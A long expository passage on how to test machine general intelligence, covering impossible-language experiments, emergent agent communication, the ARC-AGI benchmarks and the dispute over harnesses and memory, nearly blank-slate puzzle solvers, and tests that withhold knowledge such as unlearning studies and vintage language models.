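*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Korgul and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness. The researchers took puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples, and changed the spelling so that nobody could recognise the language. The puzzles required the same reasoning as before, but models did worse on average, so part of their original success had come from prior knowledge of the languages. Much stronger models have appeared since both experiments and may do better.

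### The dispute over impossible languages

Linguists call a language *impossible* if it has a kind of rule that no human language has, such as putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. Chomsky has argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones and therefore reveal nothing about how people learn.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim. They altered the English in BabyLM's training text to create a range of impossible languages, and trained GPT-2 networks on each. In the most extreme language, the words of every sentence came in random order. In one of the mildest, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English more easily than the impossible languages, and the language with random word order was the hardest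 to learn.

Critics have attacked both the comparison and the conclusion. Tim Hunter (2025) pointed out that in the natural control language the marker comes right beside the verb, so distance rather than counting might have made the other version harder for the networks. A better control would place the marker at the end of a phrase, which also separates it from the verb but follows the kind of rule found in human languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the artificial languages arbitrary. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), notes that networks learned several impossible languages easily, and that the hard ones were simply more complex or more random.

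The most damaging evidence comes from *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), which extends the experiment beyond English by comparing several languages with altered, impossible versions of each. The difficulty of an altered version depended mostly on which language it came from, and networks often learned the altered version more easily than the original. In a smaller experiment in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 did better on natural language. Its prediction error was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an odd-even rule for negation and 1.81 on a reversed version. But the experiment trained only one network on each, so chance could account for some of the difference.

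Two of Kallini's coauthors, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, now put less weight on whether a model simply passes or fails. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they argue that researchers should use the successes and failures to find out which biases help with language. For instance, a network's tendency to rely on nearby words suits human languages but is also useful for many other things. They also cite an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003), in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. So "impossible" cannot mean that people are unable to learn the rules, although brain scans suggest that they process them differently.

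The dispute matters most to people who use machines as evidence about children. If a network with no built-in grammar learned English from the input a child gets, and also shared a child's difficulties with unnatural rules, its success would suggest that a child could learn English in a similar way. A network that learned unnatural rules just as easily as natural ones would be much weaker evidence, because it might be a different kind of learner.

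Sharing human biases could even count against a learner's generality. A bias towards human languages makes them quicker to learn and other languages slower, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. A machine that learned both kinds equally easily would have a wider range. Whether that makes it more general depends on whether the tasks used to judge generality include languages nobody speaks.

### Codes that agents invent

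An agent can also learn words by acting on them. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind put an agent with no knowledge of language in virtual rooms and rewarded it for carrying out written instructions, such as picking up an object of a certain colour. It learned what the words referred to and could follow instructions that combined them in new ways. It also learned new words faster as its vocabulary grew, unlike the networks in Frank's experiment. But people wrote the instructions, which covered little more than objects and their properties.

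Inventing a code, as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did, is a different task. In a typical experiment, one agent sees an object and sends a few symbols, which mean nothing at first. The other has to pick out the object, and both receive a reward if it succeeds. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of this research, observes that agents rewarded only for communicating can produce "simple gibberish" that works for the task but lacks the properties of a human language.

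In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), agents discussed 64 objects that differed in shape, colour and style. When the agents had enough symbols, they gave each object its own code rather than reusing separate words for properties such as "red" and "square", as a person would. They did the task almost perfectly, but someone who had learned the codes for 63 objects could not have guessed the last one. The agents developed reusable symbols only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed one agent's memory.

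People tend to use short words for common things, but in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found that agents inventing a code used the longest messages for the most frequent objects, because nothing in the game penalized long messages. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) made an invented code more systematic by repeatedly replacing the listener with a new one that had to learn the code from the beginning. Nicaraguan Sign Language also gained structure as new children learned it.

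All these codes are far from a human language. They refer to a few features of a small, fixed set of objects, and their users cannot tell a story, ask about yesterday or explain what a new symbol means. The researchers also supply the symbols, the turn-taking and the reward, whereas the deaf children in Nicaragua had to establish for themselves that a gesture was a sign.

### What the results mean for the three views

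BabyLM comes close to the kind of comparison Chollet recommends, since its networks have fairly similar priors and a fixed amount of experience. On the acquisition view, it is a fair way to rank learning methods but not to rank a network against a child, because nobody has measured the child's priors. The Kalamang and Camlang tests count only what a model learns after pretraining, and by that measure a large model learns far more from one book than a BabyLM network could. If pretraining teaches a model how to learn from its context, a supporter of the acquisition view can follow Chollet and count that ability as part of the model's intelligence.

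On the raw-experience view, the head-camera models matter most, because they begin with something like what a child sees. They learn a few dozen nouns, and learn them well only when their vision has been trained on internet data. BabyLM's networks learn much more grammar, but from text in which the words are already separate, whereas Saffran's infants had to find the words in a stream of sound. None of these systems meets the view's requirement. Most of them are small and simple by current standards, so their failures are better evidence about today's methods than about what a machine could ever learn.

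Someone who holds the outcome view can disregard how many words a model needed to become fluent and whether it would also have learned an impossible language, but not how it performs on Camlang. Camlang tests whether a model can use an unfamiliar language with its grammar and dictionary at hand, as people can. GPT-5 often failed, and its near-perfect score in English did not predict how often.

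## Tests in unfamiliar environments

A model that learns an invented language from a book can still use what it knows about other languages. Chollet tried to remove this kind of advantage by testing systems on puzzles without words. In each puzzle in his first set, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, for example, by filling in every enclosed area. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

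The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, gives the history of these puzzles. The best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them, using a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won that year's competition with 24%. By November 2026 the best commercial models had scored 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

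ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can use a model to generate and solve such puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of them, little in the real test would be new. As evidence, ARC Prize cites its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given the puzzles as grids of numbers. The model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the public ARC files do, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC data, but not that it included millions of similar puzzles.

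### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to test how efficiently a system acquires a skill. It consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. A model is told which of these are available, but not what they do. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but includes no explanation of what winning involves, so the player has to find out by acting and watching what changes. Nothing moves between turns, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

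The games rely only on core knowledge, in which the designers included simple physics such as falling and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore can't use much of the everyday knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, but they still have the basic cue that the screen contains objects.

The games also had to differ from existing video games and from one another. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. They used random play to look for levels that a player could finish by luck. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

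Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 private for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so that a system can't do well just by practising on the public games.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, compared with the number people need. An action is anything that affects the game. Reasoning between actions doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes. The count includes both the actions a player takes to learn how a game works and the actions that win it, so it roughly measures experience in Chollet's sense.

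To find out how many actions people need, ARC Prize paid members of the public to come to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every game they solved. Each person could try a game only once. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The human baseline for a level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation replaced this with the median because a very good run might owe something to luck. In at least one level, an early choice made blindly could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have finished below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores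 by about half a percentage point.

The median covers only people who completed the level, so it describes a successful player rather than a typical one. On the public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one.

The score for a level is:

level score = (human baseline / model's actions)²

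A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the baseline. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more.

Suppose a game has five levels and a model completes four of them:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
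|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **15** | **5.59** |

The model scores 5.59 out of 15, or 37%. It could not score more than 10/15, or 67%, no matter how few actions it used on the first four levels, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all the games.

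### From below 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the speed of the median player, would have scored 6.7%. These models therefore seldom completed even the easy opening levels, or needed far more actions than people did.

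OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the organisation's tests of the model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

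ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 competition on December 4, along with scores for newer commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, again with the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
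| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Headlines in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

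GPT-6 Astra also learned the games from less experience than people needed. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model tends either not to learn how a game works or to learn it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that models might solve the games but need much more exploration than people.

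Astra's notes suggest that it understood the games rather than stumbling on solutions. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand, in which "retract10 to2" meant shortening the mechanism of colour 10 to length 2. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

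Astra cost much more per game than people did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Most of that $13 pays for a person's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The score does not count the computation a model does between actions, so a model can save actions by computing more. The technical report nevertheless treats the action count as a single measure that also covers time and computation.

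The competition imposes tighter limits: entrants must release their programs as open source, and the programs must run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The same team had led in June with "The Duck", which ARC Prize describes as a small language model that plays by writing and running programs. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Three other teams passed 85%, the mark ARC Prize had set for its grand prize, so human-level scores on the puzzles no longer require the largest commercial models.

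A model can do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and still do badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles but only 2.55% on the games. Exploring a game is a different ability from finding a rule in finished examples, although some of the gap in scores may come from how well a model keeps track of a long game.

Practice could also have raised the scores on the games. Developers have had 25 public games since March and could have generated many similar ones. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test from its official results, but outsiders cannot see everything a company uses in training. If Astra practised on similar games, its score would be weaker evidence of its ability to learn, although Astra would still have had to apply that practice to private games that mostly worked differently from the public ones.

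### Whether memory is part of the learner

Each model has two scores because of a dispute that OpenAI started in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness had prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from learning. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part.

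OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, use both settings.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tests every model in the same way, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. It was more concerned that people could put their own intelligence into a harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human solutions, so its score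 is no evidence that the model inside it learned anything.

*Schema*, a harness described in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), is a harder case. It has the model decide which parts of the screen are objects, write a program for how they change, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.3% with the official harness, using the same parameters. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game on which Sol scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, while the human testers had only one attempt. But second attempts alone are very unlikely to explain a rise of 82 points.

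In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness tests models from different companies through the same simple interface, so their scores can be compared. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

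OpenAI has the better argument about memory. A person playing the games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next. If an examiner erased it and left her only her notes, the test would not measure how quickly she learns. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the same settings work for writing software or answering questions. This kind of memory is therefore part of the learner, as it can be on Chollet's account.

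Game strategies that a person has written into a harness are not the learner's own. They are like the engineer's program for IQ-test questions, and ARC Prize is right to exclude them from its main results. A practical test is whether the same harness would help with a very different task. The provider adapter would, but the harness that replays human solutions would not.

Schema contains no rules for any game, but its designers gave the model a method of investigation that it had not used on its own. Chollet counts knowledge of how to learn as part of intelligence. On that basis, the combination of Sol and Schema may be an efficient learner, but some of the credit belongs to Schema's designers. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it built and tested game models without Schema. The technical report had predicted this kind of change. It noted that outsiders also first added step-by-step reasoning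 to language models, before companies trained models to do it unprompted.

Anyone can read the notes a model writes in the standard harness, but ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A high score with the adapter is therefore evidence that the model has learned something, but it provides less evidence of what the model has learned.

The choice of harness can change which model scores highest. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness but is slightly behind with the adapter. Its advantage in the standard harness may come from writing down what it will use later, a useful skill that people playing for a few minutes hardly need. The adapter can also matter more than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort.

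### Solvers that start nearly blank

The commercial models are trained on much of what humans have written before they are tested. Some researchers have instead tried to solve the ARC puzzles with systems trained on almost nothing but the puzzles.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from random parameters for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The training data covered about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the puzzles used to test the network, but not the test answers. The network also learned a separate label for each puzzle, which let it use what it learned from one puzzle on others while keeping their rules separate. Vakde chose ARC to study sample efficiency, and considers language models and entries trained on large amounts of artificial data irrelevant to that.

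CompressARC trains on a single puzzle at a time, without pretraining or outside data. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a rule that compresses the examples well will probably also give the right answer. It won third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. First place went to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer.

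*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which Case and Danger built to find out how much a system can do without a neural network. It generates short programs, keeps and varies those that describe a puzzle's examples most compactly, and uses handwritten detectors for core-knowledge patterns to guide the search. A person can read every step of its reasoning. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time, which costs $0.000035.

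| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | About 20–34% | About 4% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | About 45% | About 8% |
| AlexNot | Not reported | 13.33% |
| 76-million-parameter network (2026 competition) | Not reported | 35.69% |
| NVARC (pretrained, 2025 winner) | Not reported | 24.03% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The network in the 2026 competition also started from random parameters, and it scored higher than NVARC did the year before. NVARC's network had 4 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the 2026 network, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that NVARC made heavy use of artificial puzzles. A network can therefore solve a substantial share of the puzzles without large-scale pretraining.

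None of these systems is strictly a blank slate. Vakde's network has a built-in representation of positions on a grid, and AlexNot's detectors contain some of the core knowledge the puzzles require. Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles. These built-in priors are legitimate by Chollet's standard, but someone had to choose them with the puzzles in mind.

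The systems are also narrow. Vakde's network can only do ARC puzzles, and it has to train again when it receives new ones. Case and Danger wrote a separate version of AlexNot for a second task, in which it rediscovered equations from physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

A system that started nearly blank was briefly ahead on the games. In a 2025 preview competition, a small network called StochasticGoose scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions changed the screen and trying those first. No leading language model scored as high at the full launch, although the games were different. StochasticGoose searched the possible moves better than chance but did not work out what a game was about, whereas Astra's notes show that Astra did. So far, the systems that start with the most have adapted to the widest range of new games, while nearly blank systems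 have learned one kind of task from little data.

AlexNot also helped a pretrained system, NVARC. Together they scored 31.53% on the competition's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than either had scored alone. A system that starts from built-in rules evidently makes different mistakes from one that starts from large amounts of data, so neither approach makes the other redundant.

### How the four views read the scores

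According to the technical report, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on private games it has never seen. By that rule, GPT-6 Astra beat it on the games ARC Prize uses for commercial models. For supporters of the acquisition view, this is the best evidence yet that a pretrained model can learn new skills as efficiently as a person. The efficiency measure counts only the actions within each game, which leaves out the model's pretraining but also an adult player's decades of experience.

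OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the benchmark saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. ARC Prize accepts that Astra passed the test but does not call the model AGI. It had said at the benchmark's launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and its definition of AGI covers *any* skill a human can learn. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals and few possible actions, unlike most of what people learn.

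This position is consistent, but it makes the series much better at showing that a system is not generally intelligent than at showing that it is. ARC Prize designs each new version around whatever people can still do better than machines, so a low score reveals such a gap, but a high score shows only that that gap has closed. When it published its human data, ARC Prize wrote that AGI did not yet exist and that "This dataset is the receipt." Models now use fewer actions than the people in that dataset, so the claim that AGI does not yet exist needs other evidence.

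The results matter less to the raw-experience view. Astra learned each game by acting and observing, without instructions or examples to imitate, which is the kind of learning Silver and Sutton want. But it recorded what it learned in symbols and programs that depend on human mathematics and computing. The small solvers start closer to blank, but they have learned far too little to count as general. A supporter of this view would want one system that starts nearly blank and becomes general.

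Under the outcome view, the ability to learn an unfamiliar game counts toward general intelligence, so the results add to the case that current models are broadly capable. The harness dispute is also easier to settle under this view. People use the model together with its memory, so the relevant score is the one with the adapter. Still, a single type of game covers only a small part of what an educated adult can learn.

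Goldfeder and colleagues could accept the test as a measure of adaptability but deny that it measures generality. The designers built the games around expectations that human infants have, and discarded any game that fewer than two human testers could finish. They would therefore have discarded a game that made sense only to a player with quite different expectations. The benchmark shows how well a machine adapts to problems that suit people, and a machine could score 100% even if both it and people are specialised.

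ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to launch in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The organisers think that current AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. The new test would come closer to measuring the ability that Byrnes considers essential. It will be harder to score than a game, because a computer can recognise a winning position but an examiner may not recognise a good new idea at once. The human baseline will also be a problem, because few members of the public would invent anything important in a 90-minute session.

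## Tests that withhold part of human knowledge

A test can check whether a model makes a discovery that people have already made. Developers keep the discovery, and everything that followed from it, out of the model's training data, then give the model the problems that led people to it. Because the answer is already known, an examiner can easily recognise it. This avoids a problem with ARC-AGI-4, where an examiner may fail to recognise a good new idea.

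A participant in an online discussion of general intelligence suggested removing a whole scientific field from a system's training data, such as complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need. The developers would then give the trained system the questions that motivated the field and see whether it could invent the field. The participant thought success would at least be significant evidence of general intelligence.

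Such a learner lacks only knowledge of the domain. It has language, logic and the rest of mathematics, as the founders of complexity theory did. The test therefore examines something close to what Byrnes means by general intelligence, the ability to figure out what one doesn't know, without requiring one system to repeat all of human history. The test can't show whether a system could learn language without text.

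### How to withhold an idea

Filtering by topic is hard because knowledge of a field spreads well beyond its textbooks. For example, a programmer who remarks online that a scheduling problem is "NP-hard" reveals one of the main concepts of complexity theory. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a result together with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and any facts that imply the result in several steps. But a wider closure is more likely to remove something that the original discoverers knew.

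In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld the idea of zero as a number. They trained networks on 10,000 sums that used the digits 1 to 9, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, where the symbol 0 appeared only at the end of larger numbers. Some of the networks had first trained on ordinary English with all arithmetic removed. The researchers then tested the networks on sums like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

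None of the networks could handle zero, whether or not they had been trained on English first, but they had no such trouble when the researchers withheld a different digit. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those trained on English needed about half as many. The largest network had only 124 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current models. People were also slow to work out zero. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake count more than 2,400 years from its Babylonian origins to the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta's formal definition in 628.

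Retraining a large model for every withheld idea would be extremely expensive. A cheaper method, *unlearning*, trains a finished model to stop revealing a piece of knowledge. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used it to suppress 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model then had to solve programming problems that required the missing algorithm. It could run code, and it checked its own work to generate feedback on failed attempts.

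The table shows the average share of successful attempts, with the number of algorithms that the model recovered at least once in brackets.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6 of 20) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Without hints, Gemma recovered Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network in 88% of its attempts, but there were nine algorithms that no model ever recovered. One of these, Moore's voting algorithm, takes only a few lines of code. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and a counter, which goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. With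 step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered this algorithm every time, so unlearning had not destroyed its ability to write the program.

Unlearning may hide knowledge without removing it, so a model that succeeds could still be partly remembering. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. The failures are more informative, but only about fairly small models.

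A still weaker method leaves the knowledge in place and disguises the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that disguise can remove a model's advantage entirely in one case and not at all in another. A model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival accounts was the reinterpretation, for instance Einstein's relativity or the older theory of Hendrik Lorentz. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the real names and 48% of the time when the researchers had replaced them, while guessing would give 50%. Yet it always identified relativity, even under false names, because it could recognise the formula.

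### The Einstein test

Withholding knowledge by date is simpler than withholding it by topic. Demis Hassabis proposed a test with a date cutoff at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

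The cutoff year greatly affects how much the system would have to discover. Einstein published special relativity, his theory of space and time for observers in steady motion, in 1905. In 1907 he realized that a person in free fall feels no gravity. From this he developed the *equivalence principle*, which holds that within a small region the effects of gravity and acceleration are the same. He had published the principle by 1911, so a complete library from that year would contain the central physical idea of general relativity. The system would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and time that turned the idea into a theory, which took Einstein until 1915. A cutoff in 1906 would withhold the idea as well, and one in 1904 would also withhold special relativity.

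A fuller design for the test lets the system request experiments, and human assistants carry out any that scientists of the period could have done. An expert committee chooses the discovery without telling the developers in advance, then checks whether the system's theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

Formal equivalence is a sensible requirement, because old evidence often fitted more than one theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the supposed medium for light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether anyway. Lorentz suggested that objects shorten as they move through it, by just enough to hide the effect. A model that gave Lorentz's answer would have reasoned as well as some of the best physicists of the time,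 but it would fail a test that required Einstein's.

However, the committee should not insist on Einstein's route. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that James Clerk Maxwell first reached his theory of electromagnetism by imagining mechanical whirlpools. He later discarded the whirlpools but kept the equations.

### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained "vintage" language models, which learn only from text published before a certain date. The best known is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still ranked it among the largest models of its kind.

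Talkie's makers also trained a second model on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. If both models fail at a piece of reasoning, they are probably too small or poorly trained, but if only talkie fails, the old text it was trained on is probably responsible.

Another test is whether a vintage model can learn something that did not exist in its period, such as the programming language Python, which dates from 1991. If a model whose training text ends in 1930 writes a correct Python program after seeing a few examples, it must have learned how from those examples, unless modern text leaked into its training data. This tests how well a model learns a new skill from examples, which is much easier than inventing programming.

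Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made a more direct attempt at the Einstein test. Zhang (2026) describes it in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a feature in *Nature*. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it a thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

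For the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

The remark about pulses is weak evidence of discovery. Newton had thought that light consisted of particles, so the idea was available in old books. An examiner who knows modern physics will also notice the one answer in a hundred that resembles it, but the model has no way to identify that answer as the best. A physicist in 1899 might have picked a different one. To count as a rediscovery, the idea would have to lead to further results, such as a prediction of how the electrons' energy depends on the colour of the light.

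A newer model, TypewriterLM, has about 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its developers focused on whether a vintage model really is ignorant of later events. *Nature*'s feature and the model's paper, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), show why this ignorance is hard to guarantee.

### Whether a pass or a failure would prove anything

**Leaks.** Zhang reports that Levine and his coauthors found their 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Libraries misdate books, and a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. The newest programs for turning scanned pages into text use AI models that may fill in an unclear passage with present-day knowledge, so talkie's makers used older software.

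Developers can test for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how well a model predicts a description of each event, then tests the model with a direct question about the event. A correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak. The direct questions are needed because a model can predict descriptions of modern events poorly on average and still answer correctly about some of them. Even if these tests find no leaks about wars and elections, the training text could still contain a page about relativity, so anyone who reports a successful rediscovery should also search the text for it. A leak can make a success worthless, though it can't explain why a model failed to make the rediscovery.

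The wording of a test can give the model hints. Zhao and colleagues asked their models to invent a method for finding shortest routes and specified how fast it had to be. Nobody had told Edsger Dijkstra that such a method existed when he invented his. Hla's prompts also gave the model the photoelectric effect and the lift, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to pick them out from hundreds of other puzzles. Choosing the right problem can be a large part of a discovery. An examiner can reduce this help by mixing the important observations with many unimportant ones, or can measure it by varying the level of hint, as Zhao and colleagues did.

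**Too little old text.** DeepSeek's network learned from more than fifty times as many tokens as talkie did, and much of the text that survives from before 1931 is hard to scan accurately. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on questions that asked them to fill in a missing passage, but the version of talkie trained to follow instructions struggled. We can hardly expect a model that has trouble completing a passage to produce general relativity, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence about language models in general.

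Filtering modern text by topic would avoid this problem. A model that had read everything except complexity theory could be nearly as capable as the best current models. But it would again be difficult to find every trace of the field, and someone would have to pay for a very expensive training run to answer a single question.

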